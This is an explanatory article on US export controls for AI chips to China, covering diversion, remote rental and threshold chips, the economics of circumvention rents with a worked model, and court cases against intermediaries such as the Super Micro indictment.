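# Circumvention of AI Chip Export Controls and the Profits It Creates

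## What the controls restrict and what counts as circumvention

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it has since extended the requirement to other countries and to Chinese companies abroad. Chinese users have continued to use these chips. Some chips arrive illegally, through middlemen in third countries. Others stay in data centres in places such as Malaysia or Singapore, and Chinese companies rent time on them over the internet. Because the restriction makes the chips scarce and expensive inside China, anyone who can supply that market despite the controls may earn an unusually high profit, called a circumvention rent. The size of these rents, and the extra supply they attract as they grow, affect whether a wider control keeps chips out or mostly raises the profits of the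 people who get round it.

A restricted buyer is a company or public body that may not receive the chips without a licence because of where it is, where its parent company is headquartered, or who it is. Circumvention is any way such a buyer gets to use controlled chips despite the controls, whether or not the method is legal at the time.

### Chips, servers and the people who sell them

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, because training or running a neural network consists mostly of these operations. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones: the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022), and the later H200, B200 and B300. Its main American rival is AMD.

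Large models need many chips working together, so buyers usually buy the chips already installed in servers. A typical AI server is a metal case weighing well over 100 kilograms and holding eight GPUs, joined by fast links that pass data directly between them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that the training code the Chinese internet company Tencent published for one of its models was set up for eight GPUs per machine. A big data centre holds hundreds or thousands of these servers.

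The company that designs the chip rarely delivers it to the final user. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan. Memory makers such as SK Hynix in South Korea supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Server makers such as Super Micro Computer in California build the chips into servers. They sell directly to large cloud companies, and often through distributors and resellers to smaller customers. The last buyer may be a data-centre operator that rents the machines to tenants. Each firm knows the customer it invoices but takes much of the rest of the chain on trust. The paperwork for an order from a data centre in Malaysia looks the same whether the servers will stay there or be moved to Shenzhen a month later.

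Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Nvidia's supporters say the company cannot track everything it has sold. That defence is weaker now, because Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is running in. But the feature is optional, and Nvidia has opposed a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

Not knowing about a violation also gives a company some legal protection. The American export regulations, in BIS's *Part 736*, forbid anyone to sell, finance, transport or service an item "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule simply by ignoring warning signs, but every extra company between the server maker and the user makes knowledge harder to prove.

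### Licences and thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations. A licence is its permission for an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. Most American exports don't need one. BIS reviews licence applications under a stated policy: a presumption of approval, a case-by-case decision, or a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban.

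American export controls also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, including the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia.

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS relies mainly on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the calculation:

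TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (in trillions per second) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is why the formula has a factor of two. It includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800 (the exact figure is 15,832). On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. The 2022 rule set the threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which the A100 slightly exceeded at 4,992.

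Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single H100. The simplest conversion divides a chip's TPP by 15,832. By the National Law Review's figures, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100e and a B300 about 3.4. The same division explains how Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converted a national quota of 790 million TPP into roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The unit is crude because it ignores differences in memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, although it has more and faster memory and runs many models noticeably faster.

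### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed the first licence requirement on advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS (2023) widened the range of chips, added some forty countries, and covered companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement with national quotas. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
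- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that the H20, a weaker chip made for China, now needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it reversed course and said it would grant licences.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restricted remote access to chips in foreign data centres. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

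Regulators wrote the October 2023 and November 2026 rules to address ways around the version before each. These workarounds differ considerably in legal status and in who profits from them.

### Diversion, rental, threshold chips and licensed sales

Smuggling properly means diversion, the illegal movement of chips to a restricted buyer or place after a sale that looked lawful, though the press and politicians tend to use the word for all Chinese access to American chips. Even for diversion, the word misleadingly suggests chips carried by hand, as in the remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Diverted servers travel through third countries and intermediary companies, as Reuters points out. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder,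 over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China.

A Chinese company can rent computing time from a data centre in, say, Singapore, so that the chips stay there and only data crosses the Chinese border. For years most of the industry reasonably took this to be lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. BIS now reads its own 2023 rule as having already barred rental in some cases, where a Chinese company is a data centre's main user.

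Nvidia designed some chips to fall just under a threshold. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a high TPP and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links, to 400 gigabytes per second on the A800, without reducing the processing speed for AI work, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought both chips under control. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that she would control any chip redesigned around a threshold "the very next day".

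Nvidia had to cut processing power itself for its next attempt, the H20. The chip's TPP is 2,368, about 15 per cent of an H100's. Gupta and colleagues are right that it was more useful than its TPP suggests, but their estimate of three-quarters of the H100's performance is much too high on the measure the rules use. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's usual 80, and Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model of 2024, on H20s.

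CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from a Washington think tank, classifies the A800 and H800 as "legal circumvention". Buying them was not circumvention under the definition above, since a Chinese firm that bought an A800 in early 2023 bought an uncontrolled chip. The distinction matters because a buyer who can lawfully get a threshold chip at an ordinary price has less reason to pay a smuggler for a controlled one. When BIS moves the threshold to cover that chip, the buyer returns to the market for controlled chips.

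Legal stockpiles can also be mistaken for evidence of circumvention. Chinese companies bought A100s freely before the 2022 rule and hurried to buy more whenever they expected a new restriction. Gupta and colleagues cite Tencent's published use of A100s as evidence of evasion, but a lab running A100s in 2024 may have bought them legally in 2021. They also cite a research project linked to Tencent that used eight H100s. This is better evidence, because Nvidia could not freely sell H100s to China by the time it was shipping them in volume. However, eight H100s amount to a single server, which the researchers could have rented.

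Licensed sales are not circumvention, because the government has reviewed the buyer and approved the sale. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. The number delivered may be lower, since an approval only permits shipment. Any estimate of smuggling based on the total number of advanced chips in China must exclude those sold under license.

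The National Law Review describes another way for a Chinese company to get computing power, which is to design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. This is also circumvention if the chip is above the threshold and the designer hides who it is for. It involves manufacturing rather than resale, so no middlemen collect a margin on Nvidia servers.

### Four dimensions of breadth

According to BIS's *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls*, whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. A control can therefore be broad in some of these respects and narrow in others, although people often speak of a "broader" control as if breadth were a single scale.

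The October 2023 rule extended the controls to more chips by adding a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was still controlled regardless of its density, but a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 was now controlled too if its performance density was high enough. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

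The same rule extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, which BIS justified by the risk of diversion to China. The rule left out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which became large importers of AI chips, and exports to them needed no licence until November 2026. In most of the added countries, BIS's default was to approve sales to firms without a Chinese parent, so the extension was fairly light in practice.

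The headquarters test, introduced in 2023, is the clearest example of how wide a range of users the controls cover. Before it, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could buy chips that its parent could not. The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the test still applied, and Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end processors through operations in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the test had applied throughout (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

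Some controls, and some exemptions, depend on intended use. The 2022 rule required licences for certain items intended for a supercomputer in China. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) notes that the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos.

The 2022 rule was very broad in the users it covered inside China but narrow in destinations. A Chinese university needed a licence as much as an arms maker did, but a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore was outside the rule. Widening a control along one dimension also tends to close one particular route. Covering more items reduces the number of threshold chips, and covering more destinations makes it harder to divert chips through a given country. The headquarters test blocks foreign subsidiaries that buy openly but does little to stop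 a shell company that hides its owner. Exporters also need different information for each dimension. The destination is on the shipping documents, but the buyer may be the only one who knows the true user and use.

The breadth of the controls is also separate from how strictly BIS treats licence applications. The January 2026 policy made licences easier to get for some buyers, but it did not remove the licence requirement for any chip. A Chinese company can now have an application for H200s in Shanghai considered on its merits, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

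## How a restriction creates profits for those who get round it

Without controls, an Nvidia server would cost roughly the same in Shenzhen as in California, because dealers would ship servers to wherever they fetched more until the price difference no longer covered the freight. A licence requirement blocks that trade. Chinese companies still want the servers but fewer arrive, so the price in China rises until enough buyers drop out. The price gap is the price of a controlled chip or server inside the restricted market minus its price where it can be sold freely. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price.

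Whoever brings a server across the border earns the price gap, but has to pay for shell companies, freight and helpers, and may lose the cargo or go to prison. The circumvention rent is the total profit left after these costs and risks on all the units supplied. Economists use "rent" to mean income beyond what it takes to get somebody to do a job.

Economists developed the theory by studying other goods, mainly import licences, smuggled farm produce and illegal drugs. Their models differ on how much of the price gap becomes profit, mostly because they make different assumptions about how easily new suppliers can join the trade.

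### Import licences and the competition for them

Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, studied countries that limited imports and issued licences for the permitted amount. A licence holder buys at the world price and sells at the higher domestic price, so the licence is worth money. For Turkey in 1968, Krueger used price data on about a tenth of all imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 per cent markup for their own costs, 1,404 million lira remained as the value of the licences. Scaled up to all imports, that was about 15 per cent of gross national product. For India in 1964, Krueger estimated rents of all kinds at 7.3 per cent of national income, with import licences accounting for about 70 per cent of the total. Both figures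 are rough, as Krueger acknowledges.

Krueger's main argument is that people waste resources competing for such profits, or rents. Where officials shared out licences according to factory capacity, firms built capacity they didn't need. Where every applicant got a share, too many small importers set up in business. Where officials decided case by case, firms spent money on trips to the capital, bribes, and jobs for officials' relatives. In her model, people leave farming to compete for licences until the average income is the same in both occupations. The labour wasted on competing is then worth as much as the rents, so a restriction can harm a country through wasted effort as well as higher prices.

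American licences to sell chips in China have a value of this kind, because an approved buyer can get H200s at the official price while other buyers there pay more. That value is not a circumvention rent, since the sale is lawful. An important difference between smuggling and Krueger's quota is that higher profits can increase the number of smuggled servers, whereas the government fixed the number of licences under the quota regardless of profit.

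### Smuggling beside legal trade

*A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973) was the first formal treatment of the subject. Its smugglers buy at world prices and avoid the tariff, but bear a real cost that legal traders don't, such as a longer route. If that cost is the same for every unit and lower than the tariff, smuggling drives out legal trade completely. If the cost rises with volume, smugglers supply the market up to the point where their cost equals the tariff, and legal importers supply the rest. When both kinds of trade continue, smuggling makes the country worse off, because consumers pay the same price as before while the government loses tariff revenue, some of which smugglers spend on evading the tariff.

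A ban is different because there is no legal trade for smuggling to displace. In *Is smuggling welfare-improving?*, Metivier and Bouet studied Costa Rica's ban on Mexican avocados and estimated that smugglers brought in between 4,668 and 10,232 tonnes a year, up to four times what local growers produced. They conclude that the country was better off with smuggling under the ban than without it. This doesn't show whether the United States should tolerate chip smuggling, because the study counts buyers' gains as a benefit, and the United States restricts chips to deny Chinese buyers those gains. But the study's treatment of smuggling as a business with costs also applies to chips.

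*A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979) reports that between 1955 and 1964, rubber sold inside Indonesia for almost 37 per cent more, on average, than an exporter could earn by shipping it legally. Firms kept exporting legally at a loss while they also smuggled, which the earlier model ruled out. Pitt argues that they accepted the loss because legal exports gave them cover for smuggling. A firm that bought large amounts of rubber but declared almost none for export would attract inspectors. Most of the smuggling went through ordinary customs wharves in daylight, with false weights, grades or invoices, and a bigger legal business made it easier to hide.

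The same reasoning applies to the server trade. A distributor with years of genuine orders from Malaysia can add fifty servers bound for China with less risk than a company founded last month. Permitted sales therefore meet some of the demand that smugglers would otherwise supply, but they also help diverters conceal illegal shipments among legal ones.

Indonesian coffee shows how abruptly a quantity limit can affect a market. In 1962 Indonesia joined the International Coffee Organization and accepted an export quota, most of which went to government estates. Smallholders lost most of their legal outlet, but smugglers bought their coffee. This kept the price smallholders received from collapsing, and the gap between the domestic price and the return from legal export rose from 40–45 per cent to over 200 per cent. Customs officers had little reason to stop the smugglers, because once the quota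 was full the government could not have taxed that coffee anyway.

Pitt's price evidence should be applied to chips with care, because smuggling moves the domestic price in the opposite direction. Indonesia was restricting exports, so smuggling raised the domestic price towards the world price, and a wide gap between the domestic price and the legal return from exporting was a sign of active smuggling. In China, smuggled chips lower the domestic price towards the world price, so more smuggling narrows the gap between those two prices if demand stays the same.

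Pitt also acknowledged that a price gap alone can show that smuggling exists but not how much there is, because nobody observes how smugglers' costs rise as they handle more. To estimate that 262,000 tonnes of rubber were smuggled in 1960, or 41 per cent of the trade, he had to assume that the smuggling technology, including enforcement, stayed constant over the years. That assumption is hard to make about AI chips, because the rules and the level of enforcement have changed almost every year since 2022.

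### What a smuggler's price has to cover

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, calculated the price at which a competitive illegal market settles. A supplier pays the ordinary cost of the good, w, and spends a further amount, a, on avoiding detection. With probability r the authorities catch the shipment, and the supplier loses the goods and suffers a penalty, F. If anyone can enter the trade on the same terms, competition pushes the price down until it just covers the expected cost (the letters here are changed to match the model below):

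P = (w + a + rF) / (1 − r)

The formula divides by 1 − r because only the shipments that get through bring in money. Suppose a server costs $500,000, hiding it costs $100,000, the authorities catch one shipment in five, and the penalty is equivalent to a loss of $1 million. The price is then (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 0.8, which is $1 million. The price gap is $500,000, but the average supplier makes no profit. Four suppliers out of five clear $400,000 on each server and the fifth loses $1.6 million, so a reporter who interviewed only the four would overestimate how profitable the trade is.

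Heavier punishment raises the profit of suppliers who aren't caught. If the penalty doubles to $2 million and nothing else changes, the price rises to $1.25 million and each successful supplier makes $650,000, though the average profit is still zero. Becker and colleagues make this point about drug dealers: those who escape arrest earn more when the courts get tougher, because the market price has to compensate all dealers for the risk.

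The zero-profit result depends on all suppliers having the same costs, an assumption the paper later drops. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, most legal brewers left the business, and people who were better at bribery and evasion replaced them. In the server trade, an insider at a manufacturer or the owner of a data centre that can pass an inspection can deliver cheaply, while a newcomer has to build everything from scratch. The market price must be high enough to attract the supplier with the highest costs that buyers still need. Suppliers with lower costs receive the same price and keep the difference, which is the rent.

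Their analysis also implies that if buyers barely cut back when the price rises, tougher enforcement reduces the quantity sold but increases total spending on the illegal good. The studies of illegal drugs they cite put the price elasticity of demand at around minus one half, so a 10 per cent rise in price reduces consumption by about 5 per cent and increases total spending by nearly 5 per cent. Chinese demand for smuggled servers may respond differently to price, so the drug figure is no substitute for evidence on it.

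### A small model of the circumvention rent

The model in this part is an illustration. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the actual trade.

Let w be the price of a server where sale is free and P its price in the restricted market. The price gap is g = P − w. The quantity supplied through circumvention depends on the gap:

Q = A × g^η

The exponent η is the circumvention elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied when the gap rises by one per cent. The factor A measures how easy circumvention is, and falls as enforcement tightens. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concedes that smugglers can evade any single check, but argues that each adds cost and friction and that these compound. This is a reason to expect A to fall further when checks are used together.

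To find the rent, line up the servers in order of how much it costs to get each one across, counting risk as a cost. The supplier of the last server only just finds the business worthwhile, so the cost of that server equals the whole gap. Turning the supply equation round gives the cost of any earlier server, number q in the line, as (q/A)^(1/η). Adding up these costs from the first server to the last gives:

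Total cost and risk = gQ × η / (1 + η)

Buyers pay a total premium of gQ over the free price. Subtracting the costs leaves:

Circumvention rent = gQ / (1 + η)

If the price gap is $0.5 million per server and buyers purchase 10,000 servers, they pay a total premium of $5 billion. When η = 1, the rent is $2.5 billion and the other half of the premium covers cost and risk. With the same price gap and number of servers but η = 4, the rent is $1 billion and cost and risk take up $4 billion.

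The formula also includes the older models as extreme cases. When η is zero, the quantity is fixed and the entire premium is rent, as with Krueger's import licences. As η becomes very large, the rent approaches zero, as with Becker's identical suppliers. Real smuggling presumably lies between the two.

The case with the smaller rent (η = 4) is worse for a government trying to keep chips out. A low rent at a given gap means that many more suppliers could enter at only slightly higher cost. If the gap widens by 10 per cent, supply rises from 10,000 servers to 11,000 with η = 1, but to about 14,600 with η = 4.

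η probably rises over time. In the first months after a new rule, only people who already have contacts and shell companies can respond, and they earn a lot. Their earnings attract competitors, who need a while to find a cooperative distributor or rent a warehouse. Krueger's licence-seekers behaved the same way. So a new control may create large rents for a few people in its first year, then smaller rents and a larger flow of chips in its third, unless enforcement improves in the meantime.

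### Hwang's case that controls are too broad

Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, applies such ideas to AI chips in *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* (2026), an essay posted on a discussion forum. He argues that the larger the price gap a barrier creates, the greater the incentive to get round it. He considers this inherent in any restriction that creates rents and argues that more enforcement cannot fix it. Policymakers who lack good measurements, he writes, swing between controls that are "too broad (generating large circumvention rents)" and controls too narrow to deal with the real danger. He adds that the present system taxes American chip designers and in effect subsidises smugglers.

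The basic claim is sound, and it is why the supply equation includes g, but Hwang applies it less consistently. To forecast smuggling in 2026, he takes the share of American chip output that smugglers diverted in 2024 and applies it to the higher output of 2026. This gives 276,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. Holding the share constant ignores the price gap, which he himself argues drives smuggling. His forecast would be the same even if prices in China tripled and customs officers in Malaysia became much stricter.

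Hwang's treatment of the January 2026 policy also needs correcting, because it is the policy's cap on sales, rather than its small surcharge, that keeps the price up and smuggling profitable. He describes the policy as a cap at half of American volumes combined with a 25 per cent surcharge, and says the surcharge is too small to dent the incentive to smuggle when the premium in China is several hundred per cent. But if Nvidia could sell unlimited H200s in China at 25 per cent above the usual price, hardly anybody would pay a smuggler more than that. Raising the surcharge while leaving the cap alone would transfer more money to the US Treasury, and the smuggler would still receive the same price.

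A reader who commented on the essay doubted that there are enough data for this kind of economics. The reader wrote that outsiders know very little about which Chinese companies rent which chips from which cloud providers, how readily buyers substitute one chip for another, or how many chips smugglers move. The comment was about the essay's proposal to model how chip restrictions spread through the wider economy, but it applies equally to rents. Journalists can find out g, one of the three numbers in the rent formula, by asking traders in Shenzhen, but estimates of Q span a wide range and η is close to a guess. Hwang partly agrees, since he calls for "compute accounts" that would track computing capacity as national accounts track income. Until something like them exists, the claim that rents are large rests mainly on the size of the price gap, and the worked example shows how much the rent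 can vary even if the gap stays the same.

### How each kind of breadth changes the rent

Extending a control can bring more buyers into the illegal market, which increases the number of chips that get through, or make that market harder to supply, which reduces it. Whether a control is "too broad" in Hwang's sense therefore depends on how it is extended.

To show the difference, the illustration must also include buyers, who are assumed to want fewer servers from the illegal channel as the gap widens. The demand response is the percentage fall in their purchases for each one per cent rise in the gap. The table keeps η = 1 and starts from the earlier example. In the second row, a ban on a lawful substitute doubles the number of servers that buyers want at any given gap. In the last two rows, controls on more transit countries halve the number that smugglers will supply at any given gap.

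| Case | Demand response | Price gap | Servers | Total premium | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | $0.50 million | 10,000 | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Lawful substitute banned | 0.5 | $0.79 million | 15,900 | $12.6 billion | $6.3 billion |
| More transit countries covered | 0.5 | $0.79 million | 7,900 | $6.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| More transit countries covered | 1.5 | $0.66 million | 6,600 | $4.4 billion | $2.2 billion |

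Banning a substitute chip raises the price gap, the quantity smuggled and the smugglers' profit, so Hwang's warning fits this case best. The H20 is an example. A study of smuggling volumes by the research group Epoch AI links the licence requirement of April 2025 to a stronger incentive to smuggle. The group's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds that demand for grey-market chips seemed to fall when Washington relented in July. (The grey market is the open or half-open trade inside China in chips exported in breach of US rules.) This evidence is weak, because China soon restricted H20 imports itself and nobody knows whether the demand came back.

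Legal supply can disappear for reasons unrelated to American policy. Chinese customs in effect widened the American control by holding up H200s that Washington had approved. Buyers with urgent needs then began asking resellers for the chips, at about 50 per cent above the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

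Such a ban can reduce China's computing power even though it increases the rent. In the table, diversion rises by about 5,900 servers. If the banned chip had been supplying computing power equal to 20,000 servers, smugglers would replace only 29 per cent of the loss. This percentage is the offset rate, the share of lost lawful supply that circumvention replaces. The ban would therefore cut the total by some 14,000 servers and more than double the smugglers' profits. With η = 4, the offset rate would be about 43 per cent. Whether a government should accept higher smuggling profits in exchange for less Chinese computing power is a question of policy, but Hwang's essay presents only one side of that trade-off.

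Lists of controlled items also tend to grow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a history of CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western countries coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc, found that the regime expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. If the same holds for chips, a longer list would raise A as well as demand, since the same number of inspectors would have more goods to watch.

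**Destinations.** Extending the controls to more transit countries makes supply more expensive, because smugglers have to use longer routes, falsify more documents and pay more people. The quantity falls and the gap rises, however strongly demand responds. The total premium rises only if demand responds less than proportionally to the gap, and in this model the rent rises or falls with the total premium. Smugglers deliver a fifth fewer servers and earn more in the third row of the table, but deliver a third fewer and earn less in the fourth.

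These rows show how demand responds to the gap, but people usually think about how it responds to the price, so it is easy to misjudge which row is more realistic. When a server costs $1 million in China and $500,000 elsewhere, a 10 per cent rise in the gap raises the price by only 5 per cent. Buyers could therefore be fairly sensitive to price and the total premium would still rise. Krueger derived the same result for importers, whose total income can rise after a restriction even where demand is price-elastic. The difference fades as the gap comes to make up most of the price, as it did by late 2026, and further tightening is then more likely to hurt smugglers. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting, reports a Shenzhen trader named Wu as saying that tighter supply raises the price, but that past a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad for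 business.

How much A falls depends on which countries join in. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes, so covering Malaysia achieves little if servers can travel just as cheaply through a neighbour that the rule leaves out. Incomplete coverage can still be worthwhile. In *Escaping Protectionism*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner modelled evasion of Western export controls on Russia through third countries and found that it weakened the controls substantially, but far less than unrestrained evasion would have.

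**Users.** The headquarters test of 2023 mostly raises demand for illegal servers by removing a lawful substitute. Foreign subsidiaries that had bought servers at the ordinary price now had to do without, rent, or find an illegal supplier. Extending the rules to remote access in November 2026 removed another lawful option, and customers who could not buy servers turned to renting inside China. Rental prices for B300s rose almost 10 per cent there while American ones fell, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). A rule about users can also make supply harder if it obliges sellers to find out who owns their customers. The gap between illegal and ordinary prices then widens because demand is higher and supply is harder, and the quantity sold illegally could rise or fall.

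An exemption for a harmless use takes some buyers out of the illegal market, which lowers the profit from evasion. But it also gives evaders cover, as Pitt described in the rubber trade. A company can declare that its servers recommend videos and then use them to train a language model. Whether a narrower control makes evasion less profitable therefore depends on how well anyone can check what the servers are doing.

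### Who keeps the money

The formula gives the size of the rent but not who receives it. A server may pass through five or six hands on its way to Shenzhen, and the profit goes to whoever controls the step that is hardest to replace. If only one distributor can obtain B300s without drawing scrutiny, it can charge the brokers almost the highest price they will pay. If servers are easy to buy in Malaysia but few people know how to get them through Chinese customs, the carriers get most of the profit instead.

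Epoch AI lists two cases where the purchase and resale values are both known. A trader called Leslie Zhou handled about 2,000 chips worth some $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale, a margin of roughly $26,000 a chip. Another, known as Mike, handled 4,800 chips worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price and $230 million on resale, a margin of roughly $10,000 a chip. These margins don't account for transport, helpers or the risk of arrest, so the rent is smaller by an unknown amount. They also differ so much that applying one trader's margin to the whole market could be misleading.

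Owners of data centres abroad can earn the rent without shipping any chips to China. A Chinese company that would have to pay triple for a smuggled server will pay more than the usual rate to use one in Johor, and the owner bears little risk as long as the arrangement is lawful. Competition limits this rent. If dozens of operators can install the same servers, they bid down the price of using them until it covers only their costs, and restricted buyers get computing power at close to the world price.

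Officials can take a share too, as Krueger found with import licences. A customs officer can take bribes to let misdescribed crates through, and can charge more when there are more crates or the price gap is wider. Even an honest licensing office becomes a target for lobbying when its decisions are worth billions of dollars. Krueger also argued that people compete for the official posts themselves. This may apply in Washington too, where firms that want licences hire former officials.

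The exporting state can collect part of the price gap by charging for licensed sales. A 25 per cent charge on a server with a free price of $500,000 would bring in $125,000, a quarter of the gap in the worked example. The charge applies only to servers sold legally.

### Large rents and failing controls

Smugglers' large profits don't show that many chips get through the controls, because the price would not be so high if the chips were plentiful. Many commentators still treat these profits as proof that the controls don't work. In July 2025, after reports that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, Morales wrote in *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* that with profits so large, smugglers would always find a way. This is probably right, in the sense that smuggling can't be stamped out.

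When a control is failing, hardly any scarcity profit is left to earn. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reported that in 2024 Chinese data centres were renting out banned Nvidia chips for less than American ones charged. At those prices, the controls were doing little to make computing expensive. By mid-2026 the discount had gone. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* attributed the change to American enforcement, new investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia, and China's own block on approved chips.

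A high price does not prove that the controls are working, either. In the table above, the price gap is $0.79 million after both the ban on a substitute and the stricter control on transit countries with the same demand response, but smugglers deliver twice as many servers in the first case. Demand in China was also growing during 2026, and Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters in April, attributed the near-doubling of B300 prices to both strong demand and the smuggling crackdown. Some of that rise would have happened without any change in enforcement.

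The rent is an even poorer measure of success than the price. With η = 1, a rent of $2.5 billion could come from 10,000 servers at a gap of $0.5 million, or from 2,000 servers at a gap of $2.5 million, about the gap in late November 2026. Smugglers earn the same amount in both cases, but restricted buyers get a fifth as many servers in the second.

Judging a control therefore requires evidence on quantities. Asking prices can mislead even about profits, because a trader who asks $3 million for a server but cannot deliver one earns no rent. 方 reported that resellers in Shenzhen had told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out, and that buyers who needed machines immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

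## What court cases and investigations show about intermediaries

By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments. The prosecutors' case files are the best evidence on the intermediaries between server makers and restricted buyers, because investigators can obtain bank records, private messages and camera footage that reporters can't. Most of the contents are still allegations, though. Of the four best-documented cases, one has led to a guilty plea, two have led only to charges, and one has led to no charges.

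### From the server maker to the restricted buyer

Diversion usually begins with an ordinary server sale in a place where the buyer needs no licence. The first intermediary is the company that places the order and claims to be the final user. It may be a real business, such as a data-centre start-up, or a shell company. Often a broker who knows the Chinese customers tells this company what to order. A freight firm receives the crates in a transit country and sends them on. In China, a reseller or data-centre company takes delivery, sometimes financed by a loan from a local bank.

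A cloud company abroad may keep the servers and rent them to Chinese customers, or it may pass some of them on to China.

Most of the transit countries in the American cases are in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exports of advanced chips to these five countries now need a licence unless the buyer's ultimate parent company is American.

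### Super Micro and the buyer in Southeast Asia

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro. A court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, two days after prosecutors filed it (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member who ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw has pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself (Fortune, 2026), though the company had broken export-control rules once before.

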